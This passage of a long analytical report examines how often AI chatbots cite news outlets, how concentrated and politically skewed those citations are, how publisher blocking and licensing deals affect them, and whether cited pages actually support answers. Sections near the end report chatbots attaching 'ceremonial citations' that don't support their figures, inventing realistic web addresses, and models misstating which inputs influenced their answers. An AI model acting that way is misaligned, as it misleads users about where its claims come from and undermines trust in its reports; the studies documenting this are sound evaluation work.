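The 9 percent figure mostly reflects Perplexity, which supplied 70 percent of the links. Far fewer people use Perplexity than ChatGPT. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44 percent of American adults said they used ChatGPT and 24 percent said they used Gemini. Perplexity isn't among the seven chatbots listed. Without Perplexity, the news share in Yang's data rises to 12 percent. For OpenAI's models alone it is 19 percent, much closer to Muck Rack's 27 percent.

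Perplexity had the lowest news share of the three but gave about twice as many news links per answer as the others.

Miroyan and colleagues used the OpenAI models through the company's programming interface, and they note that the interface's web search differs from ChatGPT's.

Models from the same provider cited nearly the same outlets. Yang measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 when two models share no outlets and 1 when they cite the same outlets in the same proportions. Similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for models from the same provider and from 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different providers. A provider's models vary in size and in how much they reason, so the search system they share probably influences which newspapers appear more than those differences do. One company's products can still cite different sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Grossman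 and colleagues, who found little overlap between the sources in Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

### Concentration, political leaning and reliability

The next table covers only the news links. The Gini index measures how unevenly the links are spread across the cited outlets. It is 0 if every outlet receives the same number of links and approaches 1 if one outlet receives nearly all of them.

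| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centrist outlets | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Outlets rated reliable | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

News citations from OpenAI's models were the most concentrated by a wide margin. Reuters received 22.8 percent of their news links and the Associated Press 12.2 percent. Axios, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, came fourth with 6.7 percent. These must be shares of news citations, although Yang describes them as shares of all citations, because news made up only 19.1 percent of OpenAI's links. Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google even though its top 20 outlets received a smaller share, which Yang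 attributes to the many outlets that Perplexity cited only once or twice.

For political leaning, Yang used scores based on the Twitter activity of more than 1.5 million Americans whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registration records. An outlet that mostly Democrats share scores close to −1, and one that mostly Republicans share scores close to +1. Yang counts anything between −0.33 and +0.33 as centrist. (In the paper's text, the centrist figures for Google and Perplexity appear the other way round, but then neither provider's shares add up to 100.)

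Yang concludes that the models have a pronounced liberal bias. They cited left-leaning outlets 20 to 50 times as often as right-leaning ones, but about three quarters or more of the news links went to centrist outlets. The scores also work poorly for foreign media. Al Jazeera, El País, Le Monde and the Chinese portal Sina all count as left-leaning because the Americans who share them are mostly Democrats. Among English questions, with other factors held constant, the left-leaning share was about 10 points higher for users in Mexico and Russia than for users in the United States. Links to foreign outlets may therefore explain some of the apparent bias, but they can't explain all of it, since the estimated baseline for American users was still 18.5 percent left-leaning and 2.5 percent right-leaning.

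The reliability ratings combine the judgments of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and other raters. They cover outlets that received 81 percent of the news links, so the shares in the table can only refer to those outlets. Google's most cited news domain, indiatimes.com, was one of the few popular domains with a low rating. The ratings are for whole outlets, so a high score doesn't show that a particular article was right or that the chatbot reported it correctly.

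Yang also tested whether users preferred answers that cited more news or better news. Using 1,534 pairs of answers in which both cited news and the user picked a winner, Yang fitted a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning. Longer answers won more often. The share of news links, the outlets' politics and their reliability had no statistically significant effect.

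This is fairly weak evidence that users don't care, because the votes are noisy. When three experts judged 100 of the site's comparisons, they agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A modest preference for reliable newspapers could easily go undetected in 1,534 such votes. In the full data, Miroyan and colleagues found that users preferred answers with more citations, and those that cited technology sites, community platforms and social media. Users were less keen on answers that cited Wikipedia.

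### Academic studies from 2026

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) reused some of the same Search Arena questions, 257 about health and 175 about politics, all in English and relevant to the United States. They added 280 questions that people had asked a chatbot about climate and the environment. They entered all 712 into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary web pages, where the answers are closer to what users see than those from a programming interface. ChatGPT, with web search switched on, cited 14.7 sources per answer, eight times as many links as OpenAI's models gave in Yang's data.

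The four chatbots cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8 percent of all citations, and Allaham and Diakopoulos found "minimal representation" of news media among them. Within this group, government sites received 33.0 percent of the citations, Wikipedia 15.2 percent, academic sources 14.6 percent and social media 8.8 percent.

That fits a low news share but doesn't establish one. Three quarters of the citations went to domains outside the top 25, and Allaham and Diakopoulos give no news share for those. Newspapers could have received many of those citations without any one paper reaching the top 25. The news share also depends on what people ask. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a health authority more than a newspaper, and only a quarter of the questions were about politics.

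Allaham and Diakopoulos were mainly looking for pages written by AI. A detection program flagged about 16 percent of the pages whose text they could retrieve, and the share ranged from 7 percent for ChatGPT to 28 percent for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the program missed nearly a third of the articles in a test set from sites known for AI-written text.

Other recent studies cover narrower sets of questions. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) counts 131,514 links, and none of the ten most cited domains is a news outlet. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers only questions about the news. Neither can be used to update Yang's 9 percent, which is an average over everything Search Arena's visitors asked.

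### How the mix of questions changes the result

Users asked for a specific fact in only 19.3 percent of Search Arena's prompts. Among the English prompts, the largest topics were technology comparisons (22.0 percent), market analysis (12.3 percent) and entertainment characters (10.6 percent). Chatbots have little reason to cite a newspaper when asked which fictional character would win a fight, which was one of the ten topics Yang identified.

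Suppose, using invented numbers, that 65 percent of the links in answers to news questions lead to journalism, compared with 5 percent in all other answers. If every answer has the same number of links and a fraction *m* of the questions are about news, journalism's share of all links is 65*m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 + 60*m* percent.

| News questions | Journalism share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 6.7% | 9% |
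| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 36.7% | 27% |
| 50% | 35% |

The total triples from 9 to 27 percent although the chatbot treats each kind of question exactly as before. If news questions produced twice as many links as others, their share of all questions would have to rise even less, from about 3 to 22 percent, for the total to triple.

The best data on what people really ask come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which was updated on 26 October and covers messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage. It can't supply *m*, because OpenAI puts current events in the same category as history, famous people and other facts. OpenAI then groups that category with recipes and products for sale under "seeking information".

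The share of chatbot use that is information-seeking sets a rough upper limit on the share that is about news. Search Engine Journal, reporting on OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, put information-seeking at about a quarter of conversations and programming at 4.2 percent. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about one message in ten involved tutoring. The ranking seems to have changed little. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in August, while images and other media had grown to 7.8 percent. News questions must therefore make up well under a quarter of all messages. A survey cited in *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 percent of people in 48 countries use chatbots for news, up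 from 7 percent a year earlier, but the survey counts people rather than messages, and many of them probably ask mostly about other things.

However, the share of news questions among all messages isn't quite the right number for the formula, because requests such as help with a cover letter usually get answers without links. According to MediaPost, Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search varied between 15 and 66.3 percent from October 2024 to February 2026.

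Suppose that 5 percent of sessions are about news, that these always use search, and that every session with search produces the same number of links. If 15 percent of all sessions use search, a third of those are about news, and the journalism share in the illustration is 25 percent. If 66.3 percent use search, only 7.5 percent of those are about news, and the share falls to 9.5 percent. OpenAI could therefore cause most of the difference between Muck Rack's figure and Yang's by making ChatGPT search more readily, even if people kept asking the same things.

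News questions can't explain Muck Rack's 27 percent, though, because none of its published questions is about front-page news. Journalism's share was lowest for comparison questions, at 18 percent, so no mix of Muck Rack's six question types could produce 9 percent. A share that low requires other kinds of questions, a narrower definition of news, or chatbots that cite less news. Yang's data certainly include other kinds of questions, and a large majority of the links come from Perplexity.

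Muck Rack's questions are realistic, but they represent a minority of what people ask. Profound's *Commercial conversations in ChatGPT more than doubled in a year* puts the commercial share of ChatGPT conversations at 19.2 percent in June 2026, up from 13.9 percent a year earlier. The doubling in the title refers to the number of conversations. Profound has clients who want to appear in such conversations, so it has no reason to understate the share.

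### Visitors to a testing site

Search Arena's users aren't typical chatbot users. They went to a website for comparing AI models, and many seem to be enthusiasts. AI models and technology is one of Yang's ten topics, and traffic rose when companies released major updates. Some visitors probably asked questions to see which model would fail rather than because they needed the answer.

The site's design also affects what users ask. Search Arena was a separate tab next to a general chatbot test, so visitors knew that the models there could search. Miroyan and colleagues compared samples of 100 prompts from each and found that 61 percent of those in the search tab asked for current facts about real people, events or products, compared with 25 percent in the general one. This would tend to make the news share higher than in everyday use. The terms of service warn visitors not to enter private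 information and allow the site to publish their conversations, which may discourage questions about personal matters such as a medical result or a divorce.

The mix of languages also differs between Search Arena and ChatGPT. After English, the most common languages on Search Arena were Russian, with 11.8 percent of prompts, and Chinese, with 7.0 percent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the most common on ChatGPT after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, and that more than half of users write mainly in a language other than English. Language affects which outlets appear. In Yang's data, the Chinese portals 163.com and Sohu tie for third among Perplexity's news sources, ahead of The New York Times.

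OpenAI could settle much of this by counting the links in ChatGPT's replies to real users by type of website and publishing the share that go to journalism. It already sorts a sample of 100,000 ChatGPT messages by topic for each month, using software so that no employee has to read them.

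## Which outlets are cited in answers about the news

When people ask chatbots about the news, a large share of the links go to journalism, but a single outlet can receive a third of those links. The best-known evidence is *AI's got news for you* (2026), a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. In that study, the most cited outlet received 34 percent of the links to journalism, averaged across four products.

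Roa Powell and Carsten Jung, who wrote the report, put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025. Anthropic's Claude had written the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. Google showed an AI Overview for 61 of them. Powell and Jung collected more than 2,500 links. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that they used only links inside the text of an answer and counted a repeated link once. Journalism made up 40 percent of the links and government websites 23 percent.

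| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited outlet | Guardian | Guardian | BBC | BBC |
| Share of answers citing it | 58% | 53% | 36% | 52.5% |
| Its share of news links | 27% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| Share of answers citing the BBC | 0% | 0% | 36% | 52.5% |

IPPR headlined its press release, *Revealed* (2026), with the claim that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. That is true, but ChatGPT didn't cite the BBC at all, so any outlet with a single citation would rank above it. GB News appeared in 3 percent of ChatGPT's answers, the Telegraph in 4 percent, the Sun in 1 percent and the Daily Mail in none. With 100 questions, chance could easily change the order of those four. Chance can't explain why the Guardian's figure is so much higher, at 58 percent with a margin of error of about ten points.

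Other audits found a higher share of journalism. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, a University of Zurich study by Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025), journalism made up 73.2 percent of ChatGPT's links and 66.5 percent of Perplexity's in answers to questions in German and French about current events. ChatGPT's share varied with the wording of the question. It was 85.2 percent when the researchers asked for the most important news and 59.5 percent when they asked about a particular event or claim. IPPR's lower figure may also reflect its inclusion of Google's products, since Gemini and AI Overviews cited government sites more than ChatGPT did in a German audit described below.

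### How concentrated the links are

Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, used IPPR's data to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. It is 10,000 if one firm has the whole market, and a market above 2,000 counts as highly concentrated. The BBC's 41 percent share of news links in AI Overviews alone contributes 41², or 1,681.

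Nielsen compared the results with 2017 British figures for news reached through search engines, social media, aggregators or direct visits to news sites. Citations in all four AI products were more concentrated than news use through any of these routes. Nielsen warns that the comparison is not like for like, because most of the 2017 data come from tracking real users. Those users had many different interests and chose which links to open. IPPR instead counted the links that chatbots showed in response to 100 questions.

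The overall journalism share doesn't measure how concentrated the links are among outlets. Suppose chatbots give 1,000 links and 270 lead to journalism. If 90 outlets receive three links each, the journalism share is 27 percent and the index for the news links is 111. If one outlet receives 92 of the 270, about the 34 percent in IPPR's audit, the share is still 27 percent, but the index is at least 1,160. Muck Rack's May edition, with its 20,000 outlets, is probably closer to the first case.

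The concentration of citations also differs by product. The German think tank Agora asked five chatbots for the latest developments, with links, in politics, business, climate and migration. *The new gatekeepers*, a summary of the study by the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs, reports 4,811 citations from 675 prompts. AI Overviews gave 1,261 links to 258 websites, whereas ChatGPT gave 777 links to 120. ChatGPT cited the newspaper site Welt.de more often than the other nine sites in its top ten combined. In Yang's data from real users, citations from OpenAI's models were also the most concentrated.

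### How a publisher blocks a chatbot

Most publishers that want to keep a chatbot out begin with robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on their website. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should not visit. For example, a publisher can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site by including the line "User-agent: GPTBot" followed by "Disallow: /". The file can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it.

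Because OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, a newspaper can keep its archive out of training and still get links that may bring readers. Tests by the French search consultancy Resoneo support OpenAI's account of this separation. Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) reports that OAI-SearchBot fills the index that ChatGPT searches, while a third bot, ChatGPT-User, fetches whole pages when a user or the model requests them. GPTBot, the training crawler, supplies neither the index nor the fetched pages.

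The BBC appears to have opted out of both uses at OpenAI, based on the company's reply to IPPR. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, said the company respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to allow their content in ChatGPT's responses.

Google's two products provide the clearest evidence that such choices matter. In January 2026, according to Tobitt, a publisher could opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but opting out of AI Overviews would affect it. The BBC had no links in Gemini and 41 percent of the news links in AI Overviews. Both products draw on Google Search, so a general judgement by Google about the BBC's quality can't explain the difference. Britain's competition regulator said that month that publishers should be able to opt out of AI Overviews, and Google said it was exploring a way to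 let them.

Blocking had no visible effect at Perplexity. The BBC was Perplexity's most cited news source, even though it blocks the company's crawler and threatened to sue in June 2025. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawling companies, and that it had changed its agreements with them so that they would respect it too.

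The Swiss results are more mixed. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ) and Le Temps, two newspapers that Vogler and colleagues rate highly for quality, didn't allow the chatbots access. The NZZ received two citations and Le Temps received one. But the Aargauer Zeitung blocked the chatbots completely and was still ChatGPT's seventh most cited Swiss outlet, though that rank is based on only about nine links, all collected on one day. Allowing access doesn't guarantee many citations either. The French-language broadcaster RTS had no restrictions and received 3 percent of ChatGPT's links to Swiss media, compared with 14.8 percent for its German-language counterpart, SRF.

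Vogler and colleagues think that the Aargauer Zeitung's articles reached the chatbot through search engines. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI usually still lets Google or Bing index its articles. A chatbot that queries either one receives the headline and a short extract, so it can paraphrase and cite the article without visiting the newspaper's site. In Resoneo's tests from July 2026, about half of ChatGPT's results for questions about live events came from Google on free accounts, and 96 percent did in the slower "thinking" mode.

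A blocked newspaper's reporting can also reach an answer through another site's page. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested four models on 140 Canadian articles with web search switched on. The models readily covered paywalled stories, in most cases because another outlet had published the same news for free. The outlet that broke the story then gets neither the link nor the credit. Sometimes the other page is a copy. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* describes a case from November 2024 in which ChatGPT attributed a quotation from a New York Times article on whales to a website that had plagiarised the whole piece.

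Counting links therefore understates how much chatbots use a blocked publisher's work, and may overstate how much the outlets that rewrite that work contribute. IPPR found no ChatGPT links to the BBC, but the answers may still have drawn on BBC reporting.

### Whether licences raise citations

OpenAI pays the Guardian to show short, credited summaries and extracts in ChatGPT. In their report, Powell and Jung leave open whether this payment leads to the Guardian's prominence, though IPPR's summary suggests that it does, with the phrase "pay for and prioritise some outlets". Their data give some reason to doubt it. The Guardian's share of news links was higher in Gemini than in ChatGPT, and by BuzzStream's count in March 2026, Google's only confirmed data partnership with a news publisher was with the Associated Press.

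The BBC's absence from ChatGPT's answers also helps the Guardian. In AI Overviews, outlets other than the BBC get 59 percent of news links, so removing the BBC and changing nothing else would multiply each one's share by 100 ÷ 59, or about 1.7. Tobitt reports that the leading outlet in each product had on average four times as many links as the runner-up. If that holds for AI Overviews, the runner-up there has about 10 percent of news links, which would rise to about 17 percent. This is well below the Guardian's 27 percent in ChatGPT, so the BBC's absence explains only part of the Guardian's lead.

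German studies provide better evidence of a licensing effect. Axel Springer, which publishes Welt and Bild, is an OpenAI partner. In the Agora audit, ChatGPT relied heavily on Welt.de, while the other systems most often cited public broadcasters' sites. AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Tagesschau most often, Claude cited ZDFheute, and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk. Agora's researchers suggest that the partnership may be one reason for ChatGPT's reliance on Welt.de.

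In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries over five weeks, comparing ChatGPT's web page with OpenAI's programming interface. As The Decoder reported, Welt and Bild received about 13 percent of references on the web page and 2 percent through the interface. Welt was the most cited source on the web page but ranked 61st through the interface. If the licence is responsible, it seems to work through the ChatGPT product rather than through the model's training.

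But the web page favoured well-known media in general. Public broadcasters' share was nearly three times as high on the web page (34.6 percent) as through the interface (12.2 percent), and Axel Springer's was more than six times as high. A general preference for well-known media could therefore explain much of Axel Springer's advantage, though probably not all of it.

The largest comparison of licensed and unlicensed publishers is the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking citations, and PressRanger, which sells software for pitching to journalists. They matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 licensing deals covering 314 websites. On ChatGPT, news pages from OpenAI's partners received 10.2 citations each, 48 percent more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal. Google's partners had no such advantage on Google's products,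 and Perplexity's partners had none on Perplexity.

These averages include only pages that a chatbot cited at least once, so the study's claim that partners "get 48% more AI citations" is misleading. At these averages, a partner with 100 cited pages would have 1,020 citations, fewer than the 1,380 for an unlicensed publisher with 200 cited pages.

Large, well-known publishers are also more likely to get both deals and citations. OtterlyAI and PressRanger partly account for this by comparing how often ChatGPT and other platforms cite publishers that signed only with OpenAI. On ChatGPT, these publishers' pages received 112 percent more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages, and on other platforms they received 45 percent more. Favouritism by OpenAI can't explain the 45 percent, so dividing 2.12 by 1.45 leaves an advantage of about 46 percent that is specific to ChatGPT. This is the best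 evidence that OpenAI's deals and citations go together, but OpenAI may have signed publishers whose pages already suited its search system. The study covers a single month, and OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe the result as an association.

Only 5.1 percent of the licensed publishers' citations went to dated news articles, while 58.8 percent went to lists of the best products, buying guides, money advice and reviews. The 48 percent may therefore reflect software reviews on TechRadar more than political reporting in the Guardian.

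In BuzzStream's figures, OpenAI's partners do far better on ChatGPT than Google's partner does on Google's products, but this gap is harder to interpret. BuzzStream counted 17 partners for OpenAI and one for Google, so a gap would exist even if neither company favoured its partners. Seven of the ten most cited news sites in the study belonged to OpenAI partners, even though most of the study's news citations came from Google's products. BuzzStream doesn't report the share of Google's news citations that went to OpenAI's partners, which would be the useful figure to compare with ChatGPT's share. Gemini never cited the Associated Press in BuzzStream's data, although the agency supplies it with a feed of current news.

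Free access may also help explain why some outlets are cited often. The BBC, the Guardian and the German public broadcasters don't charge readers for their articles. The Financial Times does, but it was still among ChatGPT's top four sources in the IPPR audit. Its deal with OpenAI may make up for the paywall. Paywalls may also matter less than they seem to, because ChatGPT rarely opens a page. Resoneo found that ChatGPT opened about one in 80 of the pages it retrieved and otherwise worked from a title and a short extract or summary.

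Search ranking also matters when ChatGPT uses Google's results. Resoneo repeated ChatGPT's queries and found that one in three of the pages ChatGPT had obtained from Google appeared on Google's first page of results. An outlet that Google ranks highly is more likely to be cited, whether or not it has a contract with OpenAI.

Resoneo also looked for special treatment of partners in OpenAI's own index. It found hundreds of outlets without a deal, and their extracts had the same format, length and freshness as those of partners. Search Engine Journal points out that Resoneo didn't test whether partners get more citations. Partners' articles reach OpenAI through a direct feed, so a deal could still help by delivering a story sooner or more reliably than a crawler would.

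OpenAI's public statements mostly concern which sites can appear in ChatGPT search. Its help page *Publishers and Developers* says that any public website can. Varun Shetty, the company's head of media partnerships, told Press Gazette in 2024 that a publisher doesn't need to be a partner and only has to allow the company's search crawler. Neither statement rules out ChatGPT preferring a partner's article to an equally good one from elsewhere. In May 2024 the trade magazine Adweek reported that OpenAI was offering publishers "priority placement" and more prominent links. According to *From ChatGPT to Gemini*, a collection of news items from The Verge, OpenAI responded that the report contained mischaracterisations and outdated information.

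A stronger test would compare how often chatbots cite one newspaper before and after a deal takes effect. Axel Springer has bought the Telegraph, which ChatGPT cited in 4 percent of its answers to IPPR. If OpenAI's agreement is extended to the paper, researchers could ask the same 100 questions again and see whether ChatGPT cites the Telegraph more often while Gemini and Perplexity do not. They would also need to check the paper's robots.txt file before and after, since a newspaper that admits OpenAI's search crawler around the time it signs a deal could gain citations from the crawler's access alone.

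## Whether the cited journalism supports the answer

A licence may bring a newspaper more links, but a link shows only that a chatbot displayed the page's address beside an answer. For journalism to be the foundation of the answer, as Rzeczpospolita put it, the page must also contain what the answer says and have affected what the chatbot wrote.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. (RAG means writing an answer from retrieved documents.) In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The document supports the answer, but the citation is not faithful if the model wrote the sentence from its training data and then searched for a document that agreed.

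Anyone can check whether a cited page supports an answer by opening the page and looking for the claim. Testing whether the page influenced the answer is harder, because that depends on what the chatbot would have written without it. The usual method is to remove the page, ask the question again several times and see whether the answer changes.

### One answer through both tests

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a supermarket chain has been in trouble with the authorities. The invented answer has three sentences, each with a link to journalism:

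- The regulator fined the chain 4 million euros in March (national newspaper).
- Shoppers had paid more at the till than the price on the shelf (local newspaper).
- The chain opened its first shop in 1991 (business magazine).

A researcher who opens the three linked pages finds the fine in the national newspaper and the year in the magazine. The local newspaper reports the fine but not the reason for it. The chatbot found the reason on a consumer forum that doesn't mention the fine, and the answer doesn't link to that forum. So two of the three links support the sentences that cite them.

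The researcher then removes pages and asks again.

| Pages removed | Fine | Overcharging | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | stays | stays | stays |
| Local newspaper | stays | stays | stays |
| Business magazine | stays | stays | stays |
| All three | disappears | stays | stays |

Removing any one page doesn't change the answer, because either newspaper can supply the fine and the model can produce the year from its training data. The fine disappears only when both newspapers are removed. All the links in this answer go to journalism, but only one of the three facts depends on it. A researcher who removed pages only one at a time would wrongly conclude that journalism had no influence.

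### The EBU and BBC study

The best-known test of whether cited sources support chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the participating broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began by asking the chatbot to use that broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block chatbots lifted their blocks for the test.

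A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which chatbot had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added a point of view that the source didn't contain. For sourcing, they judged whether the sources supported the claims in the answer. On each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or choose "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team then checked the significant issues.

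The reported figures are correct. At least one significant issue appeared in 45 percent of answers, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, compared with 20 percent for accuracy and 14 percent for context. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts in the study's appendix.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
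|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| No sourcing issue | 40% | 60% | 15% | 54% |
| Significant factual inaccuracy, apart from misquotation | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues. Without Gemini, the share of answers with such issues falls from 31 to 18 percent. Yet Gemini was the least likely of the four chatbots to make serious factual errors, so a chatbot can evidently give mostly correct answers and still fail to show where they come from.

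The 31 percent is a share of answers, not links, so subtracting it from Muck Rack's 27 percent would not show how much journalism supports the answers. One bad link can put an answer in the 31 percent even if its other links are good. The figure also includes answers with no links. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, and about half of its other answers still had a significant sourcing issue.

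The prompts asked the chatbots to use a broadcaster's own sources, which probably made Gemini look worse. In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini credited claims to a source in words, such as "according to RTVE and other sources", without a matching link. No other chatbot did this in more than 4 percent of answers. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to this wording, which few ordinary users would include. The graders worked for the broadcasters whose material the chatbots were using, and the EBU campaigns for tighter rules on AI companies. Hiding the chatbots' names helps prevent graders from favouring one product, but they could still have been too strict with all four.

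When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, the answer included many figures that appeared on neither of the pages it cited. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of thorough research. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also invented realistic web addresses, some on the broadcasters' own news sites. A study that sorts links by website without opening them would count those as journalism.

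The 45 percent figure describes free chatbots in mid-2025 and may be too high for current ones, because chatbots have changed a lot since then. ChatGPT's default model during the test was GPT-4o. Even between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and this one, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July, and no 2026 round seems to have followed.

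### Other tests of news answers

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a narrower test in March 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. But few people use a chatbot to trace a passage to its source, and the test didn't measure whether the links in ordinary answers support what those answers say.

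More recent tests have mostly measured whether the answers are right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* used multiple-choice questions in February 2026, and warns that chatbots would probably do worse on open questions. In August, the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

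That is good news about accuracy. But Gemini's 2025 results show that accurate answers can have poor links, so it would still be worth testing again whether the cited journalism supports the answers.

### Answers with and without news pages

In its December 2025 slides for *What is AI Reading?*, Muck Rack wrote that enabling citations "changes the response itself" and concluded that citations meaningfully shape what AI says. The slides give no figures, examples or method for the comparison between responses with and without citations enabled.

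The claim is plausible if enabling citations means turning on web search, since the model can then read current pages. But turning search off removes every page, so comparing answers with and without it can show that search matters but can't isolate the effect of journalism. For example, a chatbot asked about a coffee machine's warranty would lose access to the manufacturer's terms as well as any newspaper reviews, and its answer would probably change even if no newspaper had ever written about the machine. The comparison also needs a baseline, because chatbots word their answers differently, and sometimes give different facts, when asked the same question twice with the same settings.

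Another slide, whose heading describes Reddit as "grounded with journalism", reports that 51 percent of answers with a Reddit link also cite a journalistic source. Two links in the same answer don't show that the chatbot used one page to check the other.

A better experiment would remove only the news pages:

1. Let a chatbot search for a question, and save every page it finds, cited or not.
2. Have the model answer several times from all of these pages.
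3. Remove the journalistic pages, including copies on other websites, and have it answer several more times.
4. Put the news pages back, remove the same number of other pages from similar positions in the search results, and repeat.
5. Compare the facts in the answers, and check which are correct.

The fourth step matters because a model with fewer pages may write a different answer whichever pages are removed. Suppose the facts in the answer change for 10 percent of questions when the researcher removes nothing, 20 percent after removing other pages and 35 percent after removing news pages. The effect specific to journalism is then 15 percentage points, the difference between 35 and 20. If most of the changed answers are still correct and complete, the news pages were easy to replace.

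Removing pages shows whether the answer used the news pages the chatbot had found. Blocking press websites and letting the chatbot search again, as in the test for critical questions about companies, shows whether it could have answered without them. For Rzeczpospolita's claim, blocking matters more, though it would understate journalism's role if some of the replacement pages relied on newspaper reports.

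Nobody seems to have published this experiment for news pages. In the closest study, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues removed one piece of information at a time. They counted a piece as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to when the piece was present, but at most once in four tries without it. If the model still gave that answer three or four times, they counted the piece as not influential.

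Zhou and colleagues also asked eleven leading models to state what each answer had relied on, using questions in which the user suggested an answer. Nine of the models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55 percent, but it also credited 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. These rates may not apply to links, because a user's suggestion isn't a web page, but they are a reason to doubt that a model's account of its sources shows what influenced it. The problem may be fixable, since four smaller models improved a great deal after training on examples labelled by the removal test.

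*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) describes an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV that was accessible through its web address but didn't appear in AI answers to open questions. In this case and one other, AI sometimes gave incorrect or unsupported answers in place of the missing information. Original reporting may therefore matter most when few other pages have the same facts, but two cases can't show how often that happens.

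### How much each page contributes

Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, estimated influence without removing any pages. They used a score that measures how prominent a page is in the answer and how similar the two texts are:

influence = 0.20*R* + 0.15*E* + 0.20*P* + 0.25*S* + 0.20*W*

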